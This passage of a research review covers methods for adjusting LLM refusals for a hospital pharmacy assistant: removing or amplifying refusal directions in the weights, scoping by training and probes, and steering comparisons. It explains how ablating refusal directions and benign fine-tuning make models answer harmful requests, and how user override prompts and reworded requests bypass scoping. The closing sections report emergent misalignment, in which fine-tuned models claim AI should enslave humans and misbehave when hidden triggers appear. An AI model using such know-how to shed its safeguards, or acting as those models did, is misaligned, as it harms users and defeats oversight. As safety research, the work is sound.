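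The software could get the same result without touching the weights. It would let the component compute its output y = Wz, measure the part along d, which is dᵀy, and subtract the share a of it:

y − a d dᵀy = Wz − a d dᵀWz = (W − a d dᵀW)z = W′z

This holds for every z, so the edited component gives the same output as the original with the subtraction done at run time. Because W′ is the same size as W, the edited model needs no extra memory or computing time.

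In a two-dimensional example with d = (0.6, 0.8), the output (3, 1) has a component of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 along d, which as a vector is (1.56, 2.08). The full edit subtracts this vector and gives (1.44, −1.08). The half edit subtracts half of it and gives (2.22, −0.04), which still has a component of 1.3 along d. The output (4, −3) has no component along d, so neither edit changes it. The output (−3, −1) has a component of −2.6 along d. The full edit raises that component to zero, which is a move towards refusal if d is a refusal direction.

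The equivalence applies to each component's output, which matters for partial edits. A half edit of the weights halves each component's contribution along d once. If the software instead halved the residual stream's part along d after every layer, only an eighth of the first layer's contribution along d would remain after three layers.

### Why a steering vector does not fit into a matrix

Ordinary steering adds the same vector αv whatever the request. Glass and colleagues say that this constant offset can't be absorbed into the weights, because an edited matrix W′ would have to satisfy W′z = Wz + αv for every input z. When z is zero, both matrix products are zero, so the equation fails for any nonzero αv.

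That is true of the matrix, but a component may also have a bias b, a fixed vector that it adds after the multiplication. Its output is then Wz + b, and replacing b with b + αv reproduces the steering exactly. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) shows how to store offsets this way to make a model's answers more truthful. Some models have no bias terms, so this edit would require adding them first.

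A stored offset shifts every request by the same distance along d, the refusal direction, while orthogonalization shifts each request in proportion to its component along d. Suppose again that the pharmacy assistant refuses any request that lies above 6 along d. A toxic-dose question lies at 7 and a request for an undetectable poison at 10. Removing a fifth of each component puts them at 5.6 and 8, so the assistant answers the first and refuses the second. Removing half puts them at 3.5 and 5, so it answers both. Like an offset, a partial edit can't change the order of the requests along d.

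### No training, no switch and no subject

Algebraically, the edit is like a rank-one LoRA adapter. An adapter adds BA to W, and here B is the single column −a d and A is the single row dᵀW. Fine-tuning finds B and A by lowering a loss over example replies, whereas this edit calculates them once from d, a and the original weights. The edit can therefore only weaken something the model already represents. It can't teach the assistant a distinction it doesn't already make or a politer way to decline.

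Unlike steering, the edit cannot be turned on or off for each request, because the changed weights process every token of every request. The hospital would have to run two copies of the model to treat pharmacists and office staff differently, and it could not apply the edit conditionally, as CAST does with steering.

For the same reason, the edit cannot single out a topic such as medicine. A question about digoxin and a question about explosives both lose the same share of whatever component they have along d. The edit may also miss some refusals entirely. Wang and colleagues used projection, the run-time form of the full edit, and found that safety directions did little to suppress instructed refusals. The edit cannot make the assistant decline holiday questions either, so the hospital would still need a prompt or another method to limit the assistant's scope.

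### Separating false refusals from warranted ones

An operator can reduce false refusals by removing a direction specific to them, but the simplest version of this edit can also make the model answer harmful requests. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured one direction for warranted refusals and another for refusals of safe requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. When they removed the second direction from Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model answered far more of the safe requests, but it also answered 46.1% of harmful ones, up from 2.3%, because the two directions overlapped too much.

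Their solution applies the projection to the direction itself before anyone applies it to the model. If w is the false-refusal direction and r, with length 1, is the direction of warranted refusals, the separated direction is

w′ = w − λ r rᵀw

With λ = 1, w′ is at right angles to r. For example, let r = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (1, 0). The part of w along r is 0.6, so w′ = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48), which becomes (0.8, −0.6) when scaled to length 1. Now take the output (3, 1) again. Its part along the new direction is 1.8, and removing this leaves (1.56, 2.08). The edit leaves the part along r unchanged at 2.6.

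This is true in general. If d is at right angles to r, then rᵀd = 0, and

rᵀW′ = rᵀW − a (rᵀd) dᵀW = rᵀW

For a given z, the edited component writes exactly as much along r as it did before. This guarantee applies only to each component separately, because later layers read an altered residual stream, which changes their z and may change what they write along r. Only testing can show whether the model still refuses when it should.

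In the same comparison, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 3.1% of harmful requests after the separated direction was removed. The group's main experiment covered five models from 2023 and 2024. They removed the direction at run time, which by the proof above gives the same result as editing the weights. The table shows the share of prompts that each model answered before and after the removal, along with scores on two tests of ability. The harmful prompts are the 100 in JailbreakBench, and ARC-C is a set of hard school science questions.

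| Model | Harmful prompts answered | Alarming but safe prompts answered | MMLU | ARC-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 5% → 5% | 60.9% → 74.2% | 52.9 → 52.1 | 47.9 → 47.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4% → 6% | 27.3% → 47.6% | 66.9 → 66.7 | 53.9 → 52.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3% → 5% | 14.8% → 65.6% | 47.6 → 47.2 | 44.9 → 44.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 2% → 4% | 5.5% → 26.7% | 53.6 → 53.3 | 46.8 → 46.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 5% → 5% | 4.7% → 30.5% | 63.8 → 63.4 | 53.7 → 53.5 |

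Every model answered more of the safe prompts, and ability hardly changed. Three models also answered more of the harmful prompts. A change of two points is only two prompts out of 100, which could be chance, but the same three models also answered more harmful prompts in a second set of 128. The largest increase on that set was in Llama-2-7B, from 1.6% to 5.4%, while Gemma-7B and Llama-2-70B answered slightly fewer.

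The gains on safe prompts also depend on where the prompts come from. The safe prompts in the table come from the same collection as the examples used to find the false-refusal direction. On 66 hard prompts from XSTest, Llama-2-7B improved from 13.6% to 42.4%, but Gemma-7B improved only from 56.1% to 57.6%. On a third set, no model gained more than six points, and two lost one point each. The edit will probably help operators most with false refusals similar to those used to build it.

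Wang, Hu and colleagues also compared their results with published figures for SCANS, a method that decides for each request whether to steer towards or away from refusal. Llama-2-7B answered 91.8% of XSTest's full set of safe prompts with SCANS and 85.2% with the edit that removes the single direction. It answered 6.5% of the unsafe prompts with SCANS and none with the edit. Its MMLU score was originally 47.6, and was 40.5 with SCANS and 47.2 with the edit. In this one old model, the edit was less helpful than SCANS on safe prompts but better at refusing unsafe ones and preserving the MMLU score.

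### How much separation an operator needs

With complete separation, the model can still refuse legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, a user asked Llama-2-7B how to cut the heads off some fish they were cooking. With complete separation, the model refused on the grounds that this was neither safe nor hygienic. With less separation, it agreed to help but warned that removing the heads could be bad for the fish's health. With even less, it explained how to do it without the warning.

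The drawback is that using a less separated direction also removes more of the warranted refusals. In Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B, the number of harmful prompts answered rose fairly quickly as separation decreased. Llama-2-13B still answered few harmful prompts, while answering substantially more safe ones. The researchers suggest that heavy safety training had made this model refuse so broadly that loosening its refusals affected harmless requests first.

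This is the main difficulty for the pharmacy assistant. A question about killing a Python process is harmless from any user, so a model that understands it has no reason to refuse. But whether to refuse a question about the toxic dose of digoxin depends on who is asking. Removing a direction that has been separated from everything the model associates with harm could well leave the digoxin refusal in place. Removing a less separated direction might eliminate that refusal, but would probably also weaken the refusal of the request for an undetectable poison. None of these experiments tested requests like the digoxin question.

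Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, offer a possible reason why the two kinds of refusal are hard to separate. They plotted Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts likely to be refused. The two groups were visibly distinct at a middle layer but overlapped increasingly in deeper layers. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a two-dimensional plot can hide a separation in the activations' thousands of other dimensions.

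Chen and colleagues also find that the weight changes that teach the model to refuse harmful prompts closely resemble one another, and that they point more towards refusing the harmless lookalikes than towards answering them. They too use a projection, but they apply it to the training updates. When the model learns to answer a harmless lookalike, they remove from that update the part that lies in the few directions shared by the harmful-prompt updates. A second loss term pushes the two groups of activations apart. Unlike a single edit, this method can create a distinction that the model didn't make before, but it needs labelled examples and a training run.

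### Strengthening refusals

Reversing the sign gives an edit that amplifies a direction:

W′ = W + a d dᵀW

With a = 0.5 and the same d as before, the output (3, 1) becomes (3.78, 2.04), and its part along d grows from 2.6 to 3.9. The output (4, −3) doesn't change, because it has no part along d to amplify. Glass and colleagues point out that amplification can't induce a feature that is absent, whereas a steering vector can. They used amplification to shorten replies, not to add refusals. Across five models, the average reply to a request for a brief summary fell from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. They had to tune the strength separately for each layer, because a uniform a = 1 produced degenerate text in early tests.

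For refusals, the main evidence comes from Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*. They call their method rank-one safety injection and present it as the opposite of removing a refusal direction, but the formula isn't an exact reversal:

W′ = W + α s w̄ᵀ

Here s is the refusal direction, with length 1, and w̄ is the average of the rows of W. Multiplying w̄ᵀ by z gives the average of the entries of the original output Wz. The edit therefore moves the component's output along s by α times that average, regardless of how much the output already had along s. With s = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 0.5, the output (3, 1) has an average of 2, so it moves by 1 and becomes (3.6, 1.8). The output (4, −3) has nothing along s, so exact amplification would leave it unchanged, but this edit moves it by 0.25. An output with a negative average moves away from refusal. The researchers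 intend a small, consistent push for an average input, and the formula produces one only if the averages tend to be positive on the inputs that matter.

In practice, it strengthened refusals. The tests covered nine models with ordinary safety training, using 550 harmful prompts and 512 everyday instructions. Five of the models are shown here.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Everyday prompts answered | MMLU |
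|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 81.3% → 99.5% | 99.6% → 97.7% | 61.6 → 61.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79.5% → 92.7% | 99.2% → 95.9% | 46.0 → 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4% → 99.3% | 98.6% → 91.4% | 45.8 → 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8% → 100% | 100% → 99.0% | 71.8 → 71.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% → 99.1% | 99.6% → 99.6% | 68.0 → 67.6 |

Refusals of everyday instructions rose most in the smallest models. Qwen2.5-0.5B declined about one in 70 before the edit and about one in 12 after it. A safety classifier judged the replies to harmful prompts, so the first column may include some harmless replies that weren't refusals. The edit also worked across languages. With a direction taken from English prompts, Yi-6B's refusals of harmful prompts in Arabic rose from 34.6% to 77.8%.

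Deliberate attacks remained a problem. On one set of disguised harmful prompts, attacks on Qwen2.5-7B still succeeded 36.7% of the time, down from 90.7%. Abu Shairah and colleagues recommend using the edit alongside other defences rather than on its own.

They then tried to restore refusals in four Dolphin models, which their makers had trained to ignore safety. The edit raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 65.8% to 100% in the version built on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 23.5% to 46.0% in a 1-billion-parameter version. The method worked reliably only when a system prompt had first brought out some refusals for the researchers to measure. Without a system prompt, three of the four models refused less after the edit than before.

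The study tested everyday instructions, so its results may look better than an operator's would. It didn't measure refusals of safe requests that sound alarming, where a general push towards refusal would do the most damage. In their work on false refusals, Wang, Hu and colleagues removed the false-refusal direction, then added the warranted-refusal direction back as a constant offset. Llama-2-7B became safer, but it answered fewer safe prompts that sound alarming and scored lower on MMLU and ARC-C. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 45.3 to as much as 64.6 because the model had become more inclined to decline, which TruthfulQA rewards. A hospital that judged the edit by such a score could wrongly conclude that the assistant had become more knowledgeable.

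## Tests of several methods on the same task

Most studies of a refusal method use their own models, requests and scoring rules, so an operator can't rank the methods by comparing published refusal rates. A few studies test several methods on the same task. The most thorough one for refusals is *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues at IBM, 2024), which compares a system prompt, four kinds of training and a classifier that reads the model's activations. The task was scoping, which is half of what the hospital wants from its pharmacy assistant.

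### How the scoping study worked

The requests came mostly from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of language tasks. The researchers used eight of its categories: sentiment analysis, toxic language detection, summarization, text completion, story composition, dialogue, question answering and "program execution", which means working out the result of a described function. They added school mathematics problems and a set of general requests, such as one for a recipe.

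In each experiment, the model was supposed to accept requests in some categories and refuse those in others. The training data contained 2,048 requests to accept and 2,048 to refuse, divided evenly among the categories on each side. The test data contained 256 new requests per category and included categories absent from the training data. The model should refuse requests in those categories too, since an operator can't list in advance everything users might ask.

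The researchers compared six methods:

- The system prompt named the accepted categories and told the model to answer anything else with "I cannot answer that." The other five methods kept this prompt, so the study measures what each of them adds to it.
- SFT trained the model to give reference answers to accepted requests and the same fixed sentence to the rest.
- DPO trained it to prefer the reference answer for accepted requests and the fixed sentence for the others.
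- Circuit breakers disrupted the internal representations of requests in the refused categories.
- A combined method applied SFT first and circuit breakers afterwards.
- The probe left the model unchanged. It averaged a request's activations at each layer and passed the averages to a small neural network, which decided whether the model should answer.

The probe serves much the same purpose as the condition vector in CAST. The study doesn't test steering, but its results show how well a probe can detect out-of-scope requests from a model's activations.

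The researchers first made sentiment analysis the only accepted task and tried all six methods on Mistral-7B, IBM's Granite-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt alone was inadequate, and the other methods' success varied by model. Among Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the larger ones generally did better, and the probe did poorly on the small ones.

### A model with several jobs

Most products have more than one use, so the researchers also tested Mistral-7B with several accepted categories. In the first case, it had to accept six categories of classification and text generation. The requests it was trained to refuse came from program execution and mathematics, so question answering and general requests were unfamiliar categories. Answer quality is scored from 0 to 1.

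| Method | Accepted requests refused | Familiar out-of-scope requests refused | Unfamiliar out-of-scope requests refused | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 70% | 42% | 0.25 |
| SFT | 1% | 95% | 28% | 0.46 |
| DPO | 1% | 100% | 54% | 0.21 |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% | 0.25 |
| SFT, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% | 0.46 |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% | – |

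Every method except the prompt refused nearly all the familiar requests, so testing only familiar categories would have shown little difference between those methods. On unfamiliar requests, SFT did worse than the prompt it started from, while circuit breakers did much better. But circuit breakers wrongly refused as many acceptable requests as the prompt did, and their answers were no better, because they are designed to preserve how the model handles those requests, including its mistakes.

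The best choice depends on the share of requests that are out of scope. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 are out of scope and unfamiliar. At the rates in the table, the probe makes 180 mistakes (171 wrong refusals and 9 wrong answers), SFT makes 81 and DPO makes 55. If 500 of the requests are out of scope, the probe makes the fewest mistakes, with 140, compared with 235 for DPO and 365 for SFT. An assistant behind a hospital login probably resembles the first case, because pharmacists at work mostly ask about pharmacy.

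DPO made few errors, but its answers scored less than half as high as SFT's on quality. The quality measure is rough, because for most categories it counts the overlap in wording between the model's answer and a reference answer. SFT may therefore have scored higher partly because it picked up the style of the references.

In the second case, the researchers swapped the accepted and refused categories. Mistral-7B had to accept program execution and mathematics, and the training refusals came from the other six categories. The unfamiliar categories stayed the same. The prompt did even worse than before, refusing 33% of familiar and 28% of unfamiliar requests. SFT refused 52% of the unfamiliar requests, DPO 78%, the probe 93% and circuit breakers 96%. The probe refused only 4% of the requests it should have accepted this time, while circuit breakers refused 16%, again the same as the prompt.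 Combining SFT with circuit breakers raised this rate to 26%, higher than either method alone.

The results behind these averages vary a lot. In the first case, the paper gives a spread of 23 points around the 79% for circuit breakers. That average covers only two unfamiliar categories, so circuit breakers probably worked much better on one than on the other. The probe's 19% has a spread of 21 points, so it probably refused requests often in some accepted categories and rarely in others.

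### Why the refusal examples need variety

SFT refused 28% of unfamiliar requests after training on two categories of refusals, and 52% after training on six. The accepted tasks also differed between the two cases, so the researchers ran another test with sentiment analysis as the only accepted task and 2,048 refusal examples throughout, increasing only the number of categories the examples came from. SFT became much better at refusing unfamiliar requests as the number of categories grew. Circuit breakers had the advantage when there were few categories.

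This is probably because SFT can teach a model any rule that fits the training examples. If every refused example involves mathematics or code, "refuse mathematics and code" fits them as well as "refuse everything outside the six accepted tasks". A model that learned the first rule would still answer a request for a recipe. As the refused examples become more varied, a list of forbidden subjects fits them less easily, and refusing everything outside the accepted tasks becomes the simpler rule.

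This result differs from the finding that refusal training spreads too far, probably because the training data differed. López-Ávila and colleagues trained their model on refusals alone, and it began refusing harmless prompts. In the scoping study, the model also saw 2,048 accepted requests, which in the first case came from six quite different categories. Those examples probably taught it to answer by default, so it answered unfamiliar requests too. An operator therefore needs varied examples of both accepted and refused requests, because the model tends to treat requests that the training data doesn't cover like those in the more varied set.

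For the pharmacy assistant, the hospital would do better with a few examples each of travel, job applications, poetry, programming, legal advice and sport than with a thousand refusals of holiday requests. It may not need many examples in total, since most methods worked well with as few as 128, although the results varied between tasks.

In another test, the model had to accept one summarization task, such as summarizing news, and refuse the others. Nearly every method learned the distinction when the training refusals included other kinds of summarization. Without those examples, SFT and DPO did poorly, but circuit breakers, the combined method and the probe could still do well. The hospital should therefore include closely related questions it wants the assistant to decline, such as those about pets' medicines, in its training refusals.

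### Why circuit breakers were hard to tune

Circuit breakers gave some of the best results, but only with the right settings. The best layers to act on differed from model to model, perhaps because models represent a task at different depths. A small change in the number of training steps could also change the results a lot. The researchers found this strange and did not explain it. SFT and DPO were much less sensitive to their settings.

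More data did not reliably help circuit breakers either. Their performance rose and fell as examples were added, and it tended to decline as the refused categories became more varied. Yunis and colleagues suggest that the method cannot easily push many different kinds of request away from their original representations at once. An operator would have to search for good settings again for each new model, and would need a separate set of test requests to avoid choosing settings that worked by luck.

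Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026) later published the study at AAAI, a major AI conference, with the same results for Mistral-7B. They recommend starting with SFT or a probe unless varied refusal examples are hard to get. A probe adds some computation to every request, and an operator that rents its model usually can't use a probe or steering.

### What the training changed inside the model

To see how the methods differ internally, the researchers compared Mistral-7B's representation of each token in a request before and after training. SFT and DPO changed the representations of only the last few tokens. Circuit breakers changed representations throughout the request, and the combined method produced both patterns. Circuit breakers had a much weaker effect on unfamiliar requests than on familiar ones, but still a stronger effect than SFT or DPO.

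The training objectives can explain much of this. SFT and DPO score only the reply, and the model predicts the first word of the reply from the last position of the request, so a change there is enough to start a refusal. Circuit breakers act on the representations directly. Yunis and colleagues suggest that the narrower change made by SFT and DPO leaves "cracks" where the model can still answer a reworded request.

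Their tests of rewritten requests fit this explanation. The researchers assumed a user who could edit only their own messages, and tried several ways of rewriting an irrelevant request so that the model would answer it. The prompt and SFT did badly, and DPO also failed often. Circuit breakers, the combined method and the probe were the most robust, but none came close to stopping every such request. The evidence for the explanation is still indirect, because the researchers didn't test whether limiting circuit breakers to the last few tokens would make them easier to bypass.

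In one of these tests, the user makes an accepted request, gets an answer, and then makes an irrelevant request. This resembles ordinary use, such as a pharmacist asking about insulin and then about flights. When sentiment analysis was the accepted task, the probe became worse at refusing unfamiliar requests in this format. The hospital should therefore test holiday questions that follow pharmacy questions, as well as those that open a conversation.

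### Comparisons that include steering

The best-known comparison of prompting, training and steering gave almost the opposite ranking to the scoping study. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested how well each method could make Gemma-2 models work a given concept into their replies, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They used 500 concepts. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F), and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

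3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any of the three is zero, the whole score is zero. A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. The average results were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.894 |
| SFT (smaller model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| Best trained steering vector | 0.543 |
| Plain steering vector (difference of averages) | 0.239 |

The plain vector was much better at detecting a concept than at adding it. The researchers measured detection by how often a passage containing the concept scored higher than one without it, where guessing gives 0.5. The plain vector scored 0.942, slightly above the 0.929 from asking a model whether the concept was present. The scoping study's probe, which also reads activations, did well too. These results favour methods such as CAST that use activations to decide when to act, although the vector that CAST then adds may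 still be the weak part.

Later work has improved steering, but prompting still scores higher on this measure. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained vectors on pairs of better and worse replies. On the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3, their vector scored 1.230 and a prompt scored 1.486. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data to choose which features of a sparse autoencoder to steer with. Steering with the best of these features came close to the LoRA score but stayed below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to a model and think this makes it less useful in production.

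Steering also tends to do worse than prompting when the target is specific. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), which covers personality, sentiment and language features, steering matched or beat prompting on the broadest targets. On the most detailed ones, a plain vector's score on Gemma-2-9B fell from 2.76 to 0.07, and a trained vector's fell from 2.94 to 1.72. If refusals behave similarly, steering would work better for a broad aim such as general caution than for a fine distinction between two questions about digoxin.

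Prompts can do worse than trained vectors when users try to override them. Wu, Yu and colleagues also tested how well each method keeps something out of a reply, which is closer to refusal than adding it. In ordinary use on the same Gemma-3 model, the prompt scored higher than the trained vector, 1.297 to 1.035. They then tested 20 rules like those an operator might write, with users telling the model to ignore its system prompt. The prompt scored 0.427 and the trained vector 0.870. Moving the prompt to after the user's message lowered its score to 0.171, although the same move helped against users who filled a long message with examples of rule-breaking. Repeating a policy late in a conversation may therefore help against some attempts to override it but make others more effective.

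*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison so far, covering 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models. Some trained steering methods expressed the target concept more strongly than a prompt did, but all of those methods had larger side effects overall. The researchers also trained the methods in English and tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, the prompt kept all of its overall gain in the new languages, LoRA kept 92% and a plain steering vector kept 46%. The plain vector still added the concept about as often, but the replies became less fluent and less relevant. A hospital whose staff write in several languages should test in each language.

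### Reading the two rankings together

Prompts did so well in *AxBench* and so badly in the scoping study partly because adding a concept requires the same behaviour on every request, while scoping requires the model to decide which requests to answer. A model may easily follow "always mention the bridge" and still misjudge whether a request counts as text completion.

The prompts also differed in quality. For *AxBench*, a language model wrote a tailored prompt for each concept. The scoping study put category names into a fixed template. A model told to answer only requests "related to Program Execution" may not classify working out the result of a described function as program execution. Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested both kinds of prompt on the smaller Gemma-2 model. The tailored prompts raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11, while a fixed template raised the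 concept score by 0.77 and lowered relevance by 0.30. A carefully written policy would therefore probably have done better in the scoping study, though it might not have closed the gap.

Of the comparisons here, only the one by Yang, Liu and colleagues, which covers images and text, tests prompting, fine-tuning and steering on refusal itself. A trained steering method usually produced more refusals of out-of-scope questions than fine-tuning did. The effect of fine-tuning also varied widely between models. With biology in scope, the same kind of training led four models to refuse 54.0%, 25.5%, 31.0% and 90.5% of questions on other subjects, while the prompt never led to more than 2.5%. Lee and colleagues found that CAST mostly beat a prompt, but they did not test fine-tuning. Yang, Jiang and colleagues count refusals only as a side effect of adding other concepts, and the remaining steering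 comparisons don't measure refusals.

The evidence also comes from small and mostly old models. The three models in the scoping study have 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. Even the comparison by Yang, Jiang and colleagues, from October 2026, used models from 2024. Newer and larger models follow instructions better. In *AxBench*, the prompt's score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to nearly 1.1 on the larger one, while LoRA's score fell slightly. The prompt's poor performance in the scoping study is therefore the result least likely to hold for a current proprietary model.

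The way the scoping study counted refusals may also have favoured the trained methods. The software looked for words such as "cannot" or "sorry" in the first 30 characters of a reply, and SFT and DPO taught the model to open with such a phrase. A prompted model that replied "I only help with summaries" would have been counted as answering. For circuit breakers, the software also counted repetitive, broken text as a refusal, though a pharmacist would probably take such text for a fault. The counts agreed almost perfectly with the researchers' reading of 90 replies, so the effect is probably small.

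Scoping, which adds refusals, is also easier than the hospital's other aim of getting the model to answer questions that its safety training taught it to refuse, such as those about toxic doses. None of these studies compares methods for doing that. A ranking of methods for adding refusals may not apply to removing them, because removal goes against the model's existing training.

None of these comparisons includes weight orthogonalization. Its results come from separate tests on other prompts, so they can't show whether it would reduce the assistant's false refusals more reliably than a system prompt or fine-tuning would. To find out, the hospital would have to test the methods on the same model with the same pharmacy questions.

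## Side effects on other refusals, abilities and conduct

Any of the four methods can achieve its aim and still change other refusals or reduce the model's abilities, including its ability to write coherent text. It may also change the model's general conduct, for example by making it lie more often. These effects can occur independently, so the hospital needs to measure each one separately.

### Measuring what should have stayed the same

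The off-target requests the hospital uses to check refusals should include malicious requests, both plainly worded and disguised with jailbreaks, because a model can keep refusing the plain ones while becoming much easier to trick.

Benchmark averages can hide a local loss of ability. If subject k makes up a share w of the test, the average changes by

Δ(average) = Σ w(k) × Δ(k)

Suppose a test of 1,000 questions contains 20 on pharmacology, and the changed assistant gets five more of those wrong. Its pharmacology accuracy falls by 25 points, but its overall accuracy falls by only half a point, and five lucky answers in history would cancel that drop. The hospital should report each subject separately and read the questions that went from right to wrong. Multiple-choice tests also don't measure whether longer replies still make sense, so people or a judge model should score coherence separately.

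Conduct is the hardest of the three to measure. Refusal tests use requests the model should decline, whereas conduct tests use innocent questions and check whether the replies are malicious or dishonest. The original model needs the same conduct test, since some of the bad conduct may predate the change.

### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets could weaken a model's safety, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They fine-tuned eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests the model complied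 with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

The effect on refusals depended on the kind of training data. Three datasets of general instructions weakened refusals in 54 of 63 LoRA runs on the seven main models. The other two datasets contained school maths problems and medical exam questions. The medical questions never raised harmful compliance by as much as 10 points, and the maths problems did so in only one model, OLMo-2-13B. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before training, 34 to 59% after LoRA training on general instructions, and 54 to 84% after all its weights were trained on the same data. The medical result offers the hospital little reassurance, because its own examples are staff questions with full written answers, which probably resemble the general instructions more than the exam questions.

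When Cao and colleagues repeated a training run with the same data but a different random seed, harmful compliance typically varied by about 5 points and sometimes by as much as 26, so one safe run doesn't guarantee that the next will be safe. Results also differ between research groups. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B became substantially less safe after training on the maths problems, while the same model kept its refusals in all of Cao and colleagues' runs on them. The two groups may have used different training settings or harder safety tests.

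A model that refuses less may have stopped telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still tell them apart and answer anyway. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained a probe on each original model. They then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions, at the last token of the request and at the last token before the reply. Between these two positions lie only the markers that hand the turn to the assistant. At each position they measured how far apart the probe's scores were:

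d′ = (mean score on harmful − mean score on harmless) / standard deviation

At the end of the request, every fine-tuned version kept between 97 and 113% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests. Just before the reply, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38%, compared with 87% for the others. For example, a request asking how to rob a bank scored 1.02 in Llama-3.1-8B just before the reply, on a scale where the average harmless request is 0 and the average harmful one is 1. The score fell to 0.52 after training on general instructions, and the model answered, whereas after training on maths it was 1.01 and the model refused.

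So the model still has the information that a request is harmful, but less of it reaches the point where the reply begins. A probe can detect this information but can't show that the model uses it, and the researchers don't claim that the shift causes the weaker refusals.

Several remedies constrain the training. One of them, *RefusalGuard*, is designed to preserve the geometry of the model's internal representations, and it kept far more safety than ordinary LoRA after the maths training. It may also limit what the model learns. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on harmful data, its accuracy on the maths problems was 63.5% with *RefusalGuard* and 72.5% with LoRA. A simpler precaution is to keep refusals of malicious requests in the training set, as the hospital already plans to do, though Bianchi and colleagues found that too many such refusals bring back over-refusal.

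### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change how a model behaves on subjects outside the training topic. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, call this emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. They then asked eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A judge model scored each reply for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent replies. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

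These rates depend heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate for GPT-4o was 6% on a broader set of 48 questions.

In control experiments, models did not become broadly misaligned when trained on secure code, or on the same flawed code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues conclude that the intent implied by the assistant's behaviour matters as well as the content of its replies. In another control, models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned. The models trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned but usually still refused openly harmful requests.

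This suggests that training the pharmacy assistant to answer toxic-dose questions won't by itself make it malicious. It also means that a model can pass a refusal test even though its conduct has become much worse.

Training on bad medical advice has the same effect as training on insecure code, and the hospital's data is far more likely to contain bad medical advice. In work that Betley and colleagues review, training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 40%. A hospital could train on bad advice by accident if it didn't check its training answers for wrong doses. A few errors may do no visible harm, since one study in the review found that the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code.

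That threshold holds only for ordinary test questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the replies were misaligned. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful conversation. Misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% in normal use, but rose to 22.3% when the researchers used a system prompt to request replies as a Python string, which resembled the insecure examples.

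Adding good data had therefore hidden the problem more than it had fixed it. By analogy, if most of the errors in the hospital's training answers were about children's doses, the hospital should ask its conduct questions in a paediatric context as well as a neutral one.

### One rate for many kinds of misconduct

Most studies of emergent misalignment report a single rate. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous advice. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment and excluded test questions on the subject of the training. Because some behaviours were common before training, they expressed each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

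Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

A rise in deceptive replies from 50 to 71% gives Δ = 0.42, and so does a rise from 0 to 42%.

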